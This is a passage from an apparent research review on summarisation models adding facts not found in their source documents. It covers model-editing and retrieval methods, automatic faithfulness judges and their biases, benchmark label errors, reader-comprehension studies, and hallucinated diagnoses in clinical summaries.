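Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that carry stored knowledge, hoping to adjust them directly. Each Transformer layer has two main components. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from the sentence that gives Biden's title to the point where the summary mentions him. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Earlier studies found that feed-forward networks hold most of a model's stored facts, and that some attention heads draw more on stored knowledge and others on the text in the prompt.

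Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can change with the prompt, so a developer cannot rely on turning down the heads that favour memory. They asked Gemma-2b, a small Google model, for the capitals of countries after giving it false information, either in one sentence or in a fluent paragraph. Then they switched off individual heads. Of the four heads with the largest effect after a single sentence, two had the opposite effect after a paragraph. Switching off one of these two made the false answer in the text 13 percentage points more likely after a single sentence but 17 points less likely after a paragraph.

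Changes that work individually can also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues tried to make the model give the memorised capital despite a false paragraph. The probability of that answer rose from 3% to 12% when they switched off one head and to 24% with three, but fell to 14% with ten. Their method, JuICE, uses only heads whose effect is consistent across types of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then adds or subtracts scaled copies of them in a second run. This can strengthen the influence of either stored knowledge or the text.

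Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, measured the share of feed-forward units active in each layer of Llama 3 8B. They first asked the model questions without a document and kept the answers it gave consistently. An answer counted as unfaithful if it contradicted a document containing the correct information. In a group of middle and late layers, more units were active for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones.

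Huang and colleagues then multiplied the activity of those layers by a number below 1, which made the unfaithful answers less likely. Because they changed the layers directly, this is evidence that the layers help cause unfaithful answers. However, the comparison covered only unfaithful answers, and weakening a layer could make correct answers less likely too. The answers labelled unfaithful were also false memories, while those labelled faithful were mostly true memories, so the extra activity might reflect mistaken knowledge rather than stored knowledge in general. The complete method, ParamMute, also trains the model to prefer the document, so its benchmark results do not isolate the effect of weakening the layers.

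Neither study tested summaries. JuICE was tested on factual recall, question answering and sentence completion, and ParamMute only on question answering. Their results may not carry over to summaries, because in these tests the document and memory give conflicting answers, so less use of memory counts as success. Nothing in the document conflicts with "Jean-Claude", and the layers that supply it may also supply "Vice President". Li and colleagues' results on heads also suggest that an adjustment chosen with short prompts could have the opposite effect on a long, fluent news article.

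### Supplying facts from a database

A developer can give a model facts from a source that people can check, instead of changing how the model uses its stored knowledge. Dong and colleagues tried this in two ways with T5-3B, a 3-billion-weight version of T5, fine-tuned on XSum.

The simpler way was to look up each article's places in Wikidata and append the facts to the article, in the form "Wimblington, historic county, Cambridgeshire". For comparison, the researchers also appended random facts about places, or random words. FactCC automatically checks whether a summary agrees with its article.

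| Input to T5 | ROUGE-1 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 43.67 | 23.71 |
| Article and random words | 44.40 | 23.72 |
| Article and random facts | 44.59 | 24.11 |
| Article and relevant facts | 44.83 | 24.15 |

Adding relevant facts raised ROUGE-1 by 1.16 points, but adding random words raised it by 0.73, or 63% as much. The extra words may have acted as noise that kept the model from overfitting. Facts about the right places raised the score by only 0.24 points more than facts about the wrong ones. Without these comparisons, the whole gain would have looked like a benefit of outside knowledge.

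This experiment may not have tested the relevant facts properly, though, because T5 never received most of them. The average article had 790 facts of about 8 tokens each, or more than 6,000 tokens in total, while T5's input was limited to 1,024 tokens including the article. Current models accept far longer inputs, so repeating the experiment with one of them could give a different result.

The other way was to correct a finished summary. A program blanked out the names in it, and a second model filled them in after reading the article. This second model was either an ordinary T5 or FILM, which has a separate memory of facts from a database. To fill a blank, FILM searches the memory for a subject and a relation, such as "Barack Obama, born in", and retrieves the matching answer. In the Wimblington example, FILM corrected the county to Cambridgeshire.

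In the earlier test on XSum's blanked-out names, FILM beat T5 on names absent from the article, but it did worse on names in the article:

| Share of blanks filled with the journalist's choice | T5 | FILM |
|---|---|---|
| Names absent from the article | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Names in the article | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| All names | 72.4% | 74.5% |

FILM was 4.4 points better when the name had to come from outside the article, and 4.0 points worse when the name was in it. This seems to show a direct trade-off between outside knowledge and faithfulness, although an answer that differs from the reference isn't always false. If the article and reference both have "Manhattan" and FILM writes "New York City", the answer counts as wrong even though it is only less precise. PEGASUS's "Hampshire" for Portsmouth is less precise in the same way.

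The trade-off did not appear in the more realistic test, where FILM corrected the places in summaries that T5 had written. Matches rose from 68.7% to 73.4% for places absent from the article and from 64.3% to 65.3% for places in the article.

For people and organisations, however, FILM made summaries worse:

| Names matching the reference, before and after correction by FILM | Absent from the article | In the article |
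|---|---|---|
| Places | 68.7% → 73.4% | 64.3% → 65.3% |
| People | 80.0% → 76.1% | 79.8% → 72.6% |
| Organisations | 66.8% → 50.1% | 74.0% → 55.5% |

Wikidata may explain part of the difference. Of all the places named in XSum's reference summaries, 19% were missing from the article but present in Wikidata, compared with only 8% of the people. Even when the right fact is in the database, a model has to recognise that it is relevant. This is easier for a village, which lies in one county, than for a company, which has links to many people and other companies. A first name such as "Jean-Claude" is therefore harder for such a system to add than a county such as "Cambridgeshire".

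Dong and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare the original and corrected names in 96 summaries. The annotators preferred the corrected name in 26.7% of judgements and the original in 22.3%, and considered both wrong in 31.3%. They report in the published version that the preference for corrected names was statistically significant. But the percentages correspond to about 77 judgements against 64, and a simple sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance.

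A database does have one advantage over stored knowledge, which is that a program can record which fact it used. It could then mark "Cambridgeshire" as an addition and link to the entry for Wimblington. That would answer the objection about misattribution, which adjusting the model's scores cannot do.

### Penalising only false additions

The experiment that comes closest to the ideal result is by Cao and colleagues, who trained BART to avoid false additions without discouraging true ones. They used EntFA, their own classifier, which judges whether a name, date or number is factual from how likely it is with and without the document. They ran it on XSum's reference summaries and then trained BART further on those summaries, with a reward for each word:

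- −2 or −4 if the word belongs to an item that EntFA labels non-factual;
- otherwise, the probability that an ordinarily trained BART gives the word, which is between 0 and 1.

Names that the article supports and true additions get the same treatment, whereas ENT discourages every addition.

Many of the items that EntFA labelled non-factual were probably true, since BBC journalists wrote the summaries and presumably had their facts right. But a model had no good way to predict these items from the article. Penalising them could still be useful, because ordinary training gives the model an incentive to guess and the penalty removes it.

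Cao and colleagues compared the results with those from ordinary training and from loss truncation, a method by Kang and Hashimoto that drops the training examples the model predicts worst.

| | Ordinary training | Loss truncation (stronger setting) | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| Items absent from the article | 42.0% | 40.6% | 37.2% | 32.8% |
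| Factual items, according to EntFA | 82.8% | 84.1% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| True additions, according to EntFA | 21.4% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| DAE | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| FEQA | 25.9 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 27.3 |

With a penalty of 2, the share of items that EntFA classified as non-factual fell from 17.2% to 9.9%, while the share of true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. ROUGE-1 fell by only half a point. If these figures are right, a model can lose many of its false additions while keeping the true ones.

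The main weakness is that EntFA supplied both the reward and the two most important measurements. If it wrongly labels some obscure but true names as non-factual, BART learns to avoid them, and the loss doesn't show up in the evaluation. If it wrongly accepts some false names, BART keeps using them and they are counted as true additions. The risk is reduced because EntFA labelled only the reference summaries during training. If BART had been trained on EntFA's labels for its own summaries, it could have found wordings that EntFA misclassified.

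The other measurements don't depend on EntFA. The share of items absent from the article fell, and scores rose on DAE and FEQA, two automatic tests of whether the article supports a summary. This is good evidence that the summaries became more faithful. But all three measures penalise true additions such as "Jean-Claude", so they cannot confirm that these survived. The only evidence for that comes from EntFA, whose figures are percentages of all items, so a model that mentions fewer names could have a higher share of true additions but fewer of them in total. Human annotators could settle this by labelling a few hundred summaries from before and after the training, as they did for XEnt.

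## Automatic tests that try to separate true additions from false ones

VeriGray's annotators had to search the web whenever the document did not support a sentence. To replace them, a program would need to find statements that the document does not support (D ⊭ s) and use a source of outside knowledge to check whether they are true (D ∪ E ⊨ s). Most automatic tests use only the document, so at best they find additions without showing which are true.

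### Tests that use only the document

The simplest test, word overlap, checks whether each name in the summary also appears in the document and rejects any that doesn't. If the document gives only a person's surname, the test rejects both "Jean-Claude" and "Jean-Marc", even if one of them is the correct first name.

An entailment test uses a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. The document is the premise, and a sentence from the summary is the hypothesis. The model labels each pair as entailment, contradiction, or neutral (neither of the two). If the document doesn't give Juncker's first name, the correct label is neutral whether the summary adds the right name or a wrong one, so the test can distinguish an addition from a contradiction, but not a true addition from a false one.

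A question-answering test turns the summary into a quiz about the article, as *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (2023) describes:

1. Pick a detail from the summary, such as "Jean-Claude", and write a question that it answers, such as "What is Mr Juncker's first name?"
2. Answer the question from the article.
3. Compare the two answers.

The article gives no first name, so a summary with either name should fail. But in that paper a single large language model performs the whole procedure, so if it knows Juncker's first name, it might answer "Jean-Claude" without finding it in the article, and the addition would pass.

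Both kinds of test do badly on summaries by large language models. Ferracane and colleagues measured the tests' balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of faulty summaries a test flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. On the dialogue summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, two question-answering tests and two entailment tests scored between 40% and 50%. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a small entailment model matched a large language model at finding errors in some kinds of text, but scored only 52% on summaries, which reword their sources.

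### How EntFA works

EntFA, the classifier that Cao and colleagues used to train BART away from false additions, gets its outside knowledge from the weights of a language model. It checks one name, date or number at a time, here called e:

1. Remove e from the summary and have pretrained BART estimate how likely e is to fill the gap, without the document. This is the prior probability, P(e | c), where c is the rest of the summary.
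2. Repeat this with a version of BART that also reads the document. This is the posterior probability, P(e | c, D). Cao and colleagues trained this version on XSum by blanking out one randomly chosen name in each reference summary.
3. Record whether e appears in the document.
4. Find the 20 items in XEnt, the human-labelled dataset, that are most similar on these three measures, and use their most common label.

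If e consists of several tokens, each probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, given the ones before.

A false addition should remain unlikely even when the model can read the document, because the document provides little evidence for it. False additions clustered near zero on both prior and posterior probabilities. True additions and supported items mostly had high posterior probabilities, and the overlap check helps to tell these two groups apart.

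Cao and colleagues compared EntFA with word overlap and with a simpler rule that labels an item false if it is absent from the document and less likely with the document than without it. The F1 scores below combine precision (what share of the items given a label should have it) and recall (what share of the items that should have the label get it).

| | F1 for detecting additions | F1 for judging truth | Accuracy for judging truth |
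|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 91.7 | 74.2 | 81.3% |
| Simpler probability rule | 55.0 | 57.8 | 84.5% |
| EntFA | 91.9 | 81.8 | 91.0% |

EntFA is hardly better than word overlap at detecting additions, but clearly better at judging whether an item is true. However, about 85% of the items in XEnt are true, excluding intrinsic errors, so a program that called every item true would be about as accurate as the simpler rule and more accurate than word overlap.

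Sorting items into three classes is harder:

| Correct label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| True addition | 60.8% | 84.9% |
| False addition | 71.4% | 56.2% |

Only 60.8% of the items that EntFA labelled true additions were true additions. Some of the others were supported by the article, so mislabelling them was harmless. But EntFA also missed 44% of the false additions, and because its "supported" label was nearly always right, it must have labelled most of these as true additions.

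These figures give a rough estimate of how well EntFA could work as a filter. About half of BART's additions in XEnt were true. If an editor kept only the additions that EntFA labelled true, about 70% of those kept would be true, but the editor would lose 15% of the true additions. The 70% figure falls between the 50% and 75% thresholds in the earlier calculation of harm and benefit.

### Why a confident model can be wrong

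EntFA depends mainly on the posterior probability. Removing it lowered the F1 score for judging truth from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the prior probability lowered the score only to 80.1. But the posterior measures how well a name fits what the model learned from XSum, not whether the name is correct.

EntFA can misjudge additions in several ways. For example, its version of BART learned from the same articles that seem to have led PEGASUS to name David Cameron as prime minister in 2020, so EntFA would probably accept that error. The tests on XEnt could not reveal this weakness, because XEnt's articles come from the same years as the training data.

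Both of EntFA's probabilities come from versions of BART, which also generated the XEnt summaries it checks. If BART learned a false association strongly enough to put it in a summary, EntFA is likely to label it as true. A checker based on an unrelated model might catch more of these mistakes, although models trained on similar text can learn the same false associations.

At other times the model has no useful knowledge. In the earlier example of five equally likely towns, no classifier could pick out the right one by probability alone. A model will also assign a low probability to a correct name if it has rarely seen that name.

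### Language models as judges

A large language model has far more stored knowledge than BART and can follow a definition of a true addition. Ding and colleagues gave several models VeriGray's categories and asked them to break each sentence into separate facts and then choose a category. They also tested smaller models trained specifically to find unsupported statements. Some of the results are:

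| | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B (trained to check claims) | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |
| InFusE (entailment test) | 46.8% | 38.0% | 14.4% |

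GPT-5 may have had a small advantage because it was one of the five models whose disagreements prompted the annotators to recheck their labels.

These scores measure how well a judge separates supported sentences from fabricated or contradictory ones. They leave out the Out-Dependent sentences, VeriGray's equivalent of true additions, so a judge could score 83.6% and still miss most true additions. When Ding and colleagues looked at these sentences separately, every judge recognised only a small share of them, and GPT-5 with web pages labelled most of them faithful.

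With passages from the web pages, GPT-5 was more often right when it chose Out-Dependent, but it did not find a larger share of these sentences. This is less help than one might expect, because the setup was very favourable. For each sentence, a search program retrieved three passages from the pages that annotators had cited as evidence for Out-Dependent sentences, whereas a real system would have to search the whole web.

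Ding and colleagues suggest that judges do not detect when they are using stored knowledge, which would explain why the web pages did not help. If a judge treats six green jackets as meaning six Masters titles, it will conclude that the golf report already supports the summary and that no outside evidence is needed. Some of these verdicts may also reflect reasonable disagreement about where knowledge of language ends and outside knowledge begins.

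Reference summaries often contain the same true additions, so they could also supply a judge with outside facts. But Kumar and colleagues found that when a judge saw a correct reference summary as well as the news article, the errors it flagged were much less likely to be real. This undid 82% of the precision gained from showing it the article. The judge may treat a difference from the reference as an error, even though an article can be summarised acceptably in many ways.

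### Finding plausible guesses

Judges also miss many of the plausible guesses that Ferracane and colleagues called circumstantial inferences, such as GPT-4's claim that Johnny was Greg and Betsy's son. When simply asked whether a summary was consistent with the conversation, ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy of about 73% on summaries from fine-tuned models but only 60% on those from GPT-4 and Alpaca, which make such guesses far more often.

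Ferracane and colleagues then wrote a separate prompt for each type of error. They used one to define circumstantial inference and ask for every example in the summary, and another to ask for real-world facts missing from the conversation. In a second step, ChatGPT rated how well the conversation supported each phrase it had found, and the researchers kept only the ones it did not rate as fully supported. This raised balanced accuracy on summaries by the large language models to 70%, with a clear improvement on circumstantial inferences.

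Finding the exact words remained difficult. The phrases ChatGPT marked overlapped with those people marked at an F1 score of 33, compared with 67 between the two human annotators. Still, the results suggest that judges overlook additions partly because they are asked about consistency in general and not told to look for additions.

### Whether judges rely on what they already know

Experiments on simple entailment questions support the idea that stored knowledge affects a judge's verdicts. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs such as "George Bush resided in Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The second statement, the hypothesis, is true but does not follow from the first, the premise. They made these pairs by replacing the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so almost none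 of the hypotheses followed. Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true.

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered that the premise entailed the hypothesis in 41.3% of cases where it treated the hypothesis as true, and in 18.8% of cases where it did not. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to make this mistake with hypotheses they treated as true. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

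In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the wording of valid inferences but replaced the names with those of other well-known people, places or things. The inferences were still valid, but the share that GPT-3.5 labelled valid fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. The original names had apparently helped it recall that the conclusions were true. This makes it less likely that the earlier result arose because statements a model labels as true differ in some other way, such as being vaguer and therefore easier to infer.

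Hiding names can reduce this reliance on memory. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) lists replacing names with their types, such as "person X", as a remedy researchers have tried for other tasks. This could help a judge check what Juncker told the European Parliament, but not his first name, because replacing both "Mr Juncker" and "Jean-Claude Juncker" with "person X" would remove the addition the judge is supposed to find.

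*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested whether outside knowledge affects how a model judges summaries. It used Wikipedia articles and altered versions in which a fact had been made false. For each version, GPT-4o-mini scored one statement that the text supported and one that it did not. The model scored the unsupported statement higher in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and in 3.1% with the altered ones, where that statement was true in the real world. The average gap between the two scores was also smaller with the altered articles.

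The 3.1% rate is small, but it counts only cases in which the judge preferred the wrong statement. It excludes cases in which the judge gave both statements a high score, and that mistake is more relevant when a summary adds information that is not in the document.

Newer judge models seem much better at following a text that contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to grade answers against a reference answer, even when it was false. To create the false references, the researchers replaced the correct answer, such as the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, with a similar one, such as another goalkeeper, or with a random one, such as someone unconnected to football. With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while GPT-5's fell by no more than 2.8. The drop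 nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given, so the task format did not cause it.

Changing the prompt did not fully solve this for GPT-4o. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced the fall from 37 to 23 points on one dataset. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the fall from 49 to 66 points on science questions with random replacements.

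GPT-5 nearly always followed a reference that contradicted its knowledge, yet it missed most true additions in VeriGray. The tasks and prompts differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that a contradiction is visible in the text. If a summary adds "Jean-Claude" to an article's "Mr Juncker", nothing in the article conflicts with it, so a judge model that has learned the name may fail to flag it as an addition. Better handling of knowledge conflicts may therefore do little to improve the detection of true additions.

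Models judge claims much less accurately from stored knowledge alone than with the source document. Kumar and colleagues had three models judge claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking benchmarks, with and without the sources. Their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Judges use the document for most of their verdicts, and memory probably matters most for well-known facts, which are also the facts that summarisers are most likely to add correctly.

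### Mistakes in the benchmarks

Researchers evaluate automatic judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels, but those labels contain the same confusion about outside knowledge. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models check 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. The researchers then reviewed 344 claims on which a model disagreed with the human label and gave a convincing explanation. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and another 159 ambiguous claims (9.1%). They warn that these rates do not apply to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the claims.

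Outside knowledge was the main problem in 20% of the ambiguous claims. In one, a judge needed to know that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. Another 38% involved incomplete or indirect information in the document, including claims that give a person's full name when the document does not. The addition of "Jean-Claude" would belong in this group, so the share of ambiguous claims that involve additions is probably higher than 20%.

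Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind several larger models that it had appeared to beat. But the corrections may have introduced a new bias, because Seo and colleagues reviewed only claims on which a model disagreed with the annotators. If the annotators and models had all failed to recognise an addition as true, nobody would have reviewed it.

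### The effect on published scores

A judge that misses true additions makes models look more faithful to their documents than they are. The effect is largest for models that add many true facts, so it can also change rankings. The example below assumes a judge that catches every false statement but misses three quarters of the true additions. Model A has GPT-5's approximate rates from VeriGray, and model B is invented.

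| Share of sentences | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False additions and other unfaithful content | 6% | 10% |
| True additions | 16% | 4% |
| Failures under closed-domain faithfulness | 22% | 14% |
| Failures that the judge reports | 10% | 11% |

Model B keeps to its documents more closely, but the judge ranks model A slightly higher. This ranking might suit a reader who welcomes true additions. It is misleading on a leaderboard presented as a measure of closed-domain faithfulness, because the score falls between the two standards, at a point that depends on the judge's own knowledge.

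Tests that rely on overlap or entailment have the opposite bias, since they count true additions as errors and often reject faithful paraphrases.

Small differences in automatic scores can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to outside knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace raised summaries' scores on entailment tests and specialised checkers such as AlignScore by adding empty stock phrases. The increase often exceeded the difference between a more faithful model and a less faithful one. The gains of 2 to 4 AlignScore points from adjusted decoding may therefore reflect changes in style as well as faithfulness.

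The results of training BART with EntFA are also less certain because part of the evidence that its summaries became more faithful came from FEQA and DAE. Cao and colleagues report that these tests have correlations of only 0.02 and 0.04 with human judgements of XSum summaries. EntFA's correlation is 0.18, the highest of the tests they compared but still weak. The fall in names absent from the article is better evidence because it does not depend on any of these tests.

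Leaderboards could measure the bias directly by running their judges on sentences that people have labelled as true additions, such as those in VeriGray, and publishing the share that pass.

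## What added facts do for readers, in medicine and in news

The argument for adding facts assumes that they help readers. Annotating summaries cannot show whether they do, but a simple experiment could. One group would read "The fire was in Wimblington" and another "The fire was in Wimblington, Cambridgeshire", and both would then say where the fire was and what the article had reported. The first answer would measure the benefit, and the second would show whether readers wrongly believed the added fact came from the article. No published study seems to have done this. The closest experiments test plain-language summaries, which explain research to non-specialists, and most of these experiments change several things at once.

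### Experiments with readers

Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021), in *How to Put It Plainly?*, came closest to isolating the effect of added information. They ran two randomised studies, each with over 2,200 members of the public, using human-written summaries of psychological meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). In one comparison, some readers also received an explanation of what a meta-analysis is, which psychologists would not need.

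| Correct answers | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What a meta-analysis is | 62.9% | 68.6% |
| What these researchers had done | 35.5% | 45.9% |

The explanation also made readers more likely to prefer evidence from a meta-analysis in a decision task. Readers learned the added information, but it had no significant effect on how much they learned about the findings or how easy they found the summary. Learning the added fact would be enough for "Cambridgeshire", where that fact is what the reader lacks. The result is less encouraging for definitions, which are supposed to make the surrounding text clearer.

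Other extra information made the summaries less pleasant to read. A glossary of statistical terms lowered ease ratings from about 6.1 to 5.7 for simple summaries and from 6.0 to 5.5 for complex ones. Details of how the original studies had measured things also lowered the ratings, without significantly changing what readers learned. Those details came from the research itself rather than from outside knowledge, but the result shows that true and relevant information can put readers off.

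Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three studies, each asking about 200 people to read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of difficulty. When an expert wrote the summaries, people new to a topic rated the plainest version 1.49 points easier than sentences from the paper on a five-point scale. People who knew the topic well found the versions about equally easy and skipped more sections of the plainest one.

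In the third study, a language model explained technical details instead of dropping them, so the plainest summaries averaged about 1,000 words. They still helped people who knew little about the topic, but not other readers. These results come from readers' own ratings rather than comprehension tests, and the plain versions also used simpler words. The readers didn't see the false additions that a model might make, because one of the researchers had checked the machine-written summaries first. In the second study this meant replacing 14 of 120 passages.

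Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, go further and claim to have demonstrated the benefit of background information, but their evidence is a correlation. They had 150 people answer questions about summaries of biomedical papers and then rate the summaries, including whether they added necessary background. Higher ratings for background went with more correct answers, but ratings for faithfulness, coherence, informativeness and simplicity did so about as strongly. Readers who understand a summary may rate everything about it more highly.

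The same study also includes something closer to an experiment, in which some of the prompts included an instruction for GPT-4 to add background that would help the reader. None of GPT-4's summaries scored significantly higher for background than the human-written ones, and people answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, did better in *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026). Fifty people read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then three that GPT-5.2 tailored to them after they had asked a chatbot questions about each review. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83 (95% range for the gain, 0.21 to 1.39). The chat itself may have caused much of this gain, and practice could have helped too, because everyone read the expert-written summaries first. Thirteen people scored lower with the tailored summaries.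 Among the five whose scores fell most, the researchers found cases in which the chatbot had speculated or strayed from the main findings.

Readers' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In Chan and colleagues' study, people rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine qualities, including faithfulness, but their ratings barely correlated with comprehension. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, reports that plain-language versions of hospital notes helped patients, especially those with limited health literacy. That study also compared whole rewritten texts, so it cannot show whether added facts were responsible.

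### Explanations in medical summaries

Writers of plain-language medical summaries have to add information, because papers for specialists leave out what specialists already know. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical degrees examined 2,740 sentences from 200 summaries that researchers had written of their own papers. They classed 44% of the sentences as "elaborative explanations", which introduce new content. About two thirds of these, or 29% of all the sentences, had no matching sentence in the paper's abstract.

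Much of this content may not be outside knowledge. Only 82 of the 1,213 explanations were definitions and 10 were examples, while 512 described methods or results, and the summary writers presumably took many of these from the full paper. An abstract is an incomplete source, like an XSum article without its opening sentence, so comparing a summary with the abstract alone makes writers seem to add more outside knowledge than they did.

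When a language model sees only a paper's abstract, anything it adds must come from stored knowledge or guesswork. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had two senior medical students check plain-language summaries of 115 clinical trials. GPT-4 made at least one false addition in 31% of its summaries and Llama-2 in 38%. Alpaca did so in only 7%, but it mostly copied the abstract and left the text hard to read.

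Some of the additions were what a lay reader needs. GPT-4 added that whiplash is an injury from a hard jerk of the head, and Llama-2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth". Other additions were dangerous. In writing about a trial of morphine injections for arthritic knees, GPT-4 added that such an injection could help "granny or grandpa". Llama-2 wrote that the drug raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones, but the abstract said only that the researchers had set out to test this in rats. This claim reads like a definition of the drug, so a lay reader has no more reason to doubt it than the explanation of whiplash.

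Checking an explanation requires a source other than the abstract. PlainQAFact, the program that You and Guo built, works as follows:

1. A classifier decides whether each sentence simplifies something in the abstract or adds an explanation.
2. For an explanation, the program retrieves related passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
3. The program turns the sentence into a quiz, as other question-answering tests do, but discards questions that the summary itself cannot answer.
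4. It takes the answers from the abstract, plus the retrieved passages if the sentence is an explanation, and scores how closely they match the summary.

With n_s simplifying sentences and n_e explanations, whose average scores are s and e, the summary's score is

(s × n_s + e × n_e) ÷ (n_s + n_e).

If a summary explains what a bronchodilator is and the abstract never mentions one, a program that checks summaries can look for support in reference works instead of rejecting the sentence.

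You and Guo tested this on correct summaries and on versions that GPT-4o had made false. They measured how often a correct text scored above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. For explanations, the abstract alone gave 73%, and adding both reference works raised this to 81%. Without retrieving anything, GPT-4o did better than PlainQAFact, though its scores varied more from run to run.

The program did much worse on a separate set of summaries written by language models, scoring 66%, below several older tests that use only the source. You and Guo plausibly blame incomplete labels in that dataset, but errors that GPT-4o inserts on purpose may also be easier to catch than those that models make naturally. The first step is also weak, because the human annotators often disagreed about what counted as an explanation (their kappa was 0.43), and a sentence in the wrong class gets the wrong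 check. Retrieval can also return irrelevant passages, or none containing the answer.

Tailoring a summary to its reader seems to make the added explanations less reliable. Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write summaries with and without information from each reader's survey, then had it check each explanation against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research.

| GPT-5.2's summaries | Not tailored | Tailored |
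|---|---|---|
| Share of the reader's questions covered | 43% | 56% |
| Simplified statements that the abstract supports | 98% | 95% |
| Explanations that the PubMed passages support | 64% | 51% |

The tailored summaries answered more of what readers wanted to know, but the checker could confirm only half of their explanations. An unconfirmed explanation may still be true, since five passages from research papers may well omit a basic definition. Still, the difference between the two columns is hard to dismiss, and the statements drawn from the abstract hardly changed.

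### Inferred diagnoses in clinical notes

A plain-language summary mostly needs general facts, such as what a bronchodilator does, and a model can learn those in pretraining. A clinical note is about one patient, whose history the model cannot have learned that way, so if it adds a diagnosis to the note, it must have inferred it or made it up. Ferracane and colleagues' warning about inferred diabetes applies here, because another doctor may act on the guess.

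*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* describes a language model that summarised 31 calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with heart attacks. One caller mentioned a patient's altered mental status and history of cirrhosis, and the summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Nobody on the call had made that diagnosis. It was a reasonable guess, but confusion in someone this ill can have other causes, and the receiving team might not look for them if they believed a colleague had already made the diagnosis. A false belief about where the information came from matters more here than it does for Juncker's first name, because a doctor gives more weight to another doctor's diagnosis than to a program's guess.

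The model also wrote several times that a patient had received a drug when the caller had said only that the drug was ready or being considered.

Clinicians make some inferences so routinely that researchers disagree about whether to count them as hallucinations. The raters in the transfer study labelled even plausible inferences as hallucinations. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, by contrast, describes a test that allowed a model to infer anaemia from low haemoglobin and hypertension from elevated blood pressure. Low haemoglobin is close to the definition of anaemia, so that inference needs little outside knowledge. Inferring hypertension is more doubtful, because one high reading is not enough for a diagnosis.

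Such choices partly explain why published rates of hallucination in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, as summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and judged 44% of the hallucinations, or about 84 sentences (0.65% of the total), serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18% chance of containing a serious one.

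Invented facts may be more serious than misread ones. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in summaries at a Japanese hospital, 10 of them major. Five of the six outright fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. Severity also varies between settings. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers of summaries for 100 emergency visits judged that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

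Many clinical errors are unrelated to outside knowledge. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, 23% to 25% of outputs from reports on stroke treatment contained a hallucination, and three quarters of the errors concerned the side of the body or the blood vessel involved. The models seem to have mixed up terms common in such reports. Omissions are often the larger problem. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate. The ten physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* complained more about missing and confusing information than about hallucinations, though one summary had changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe".

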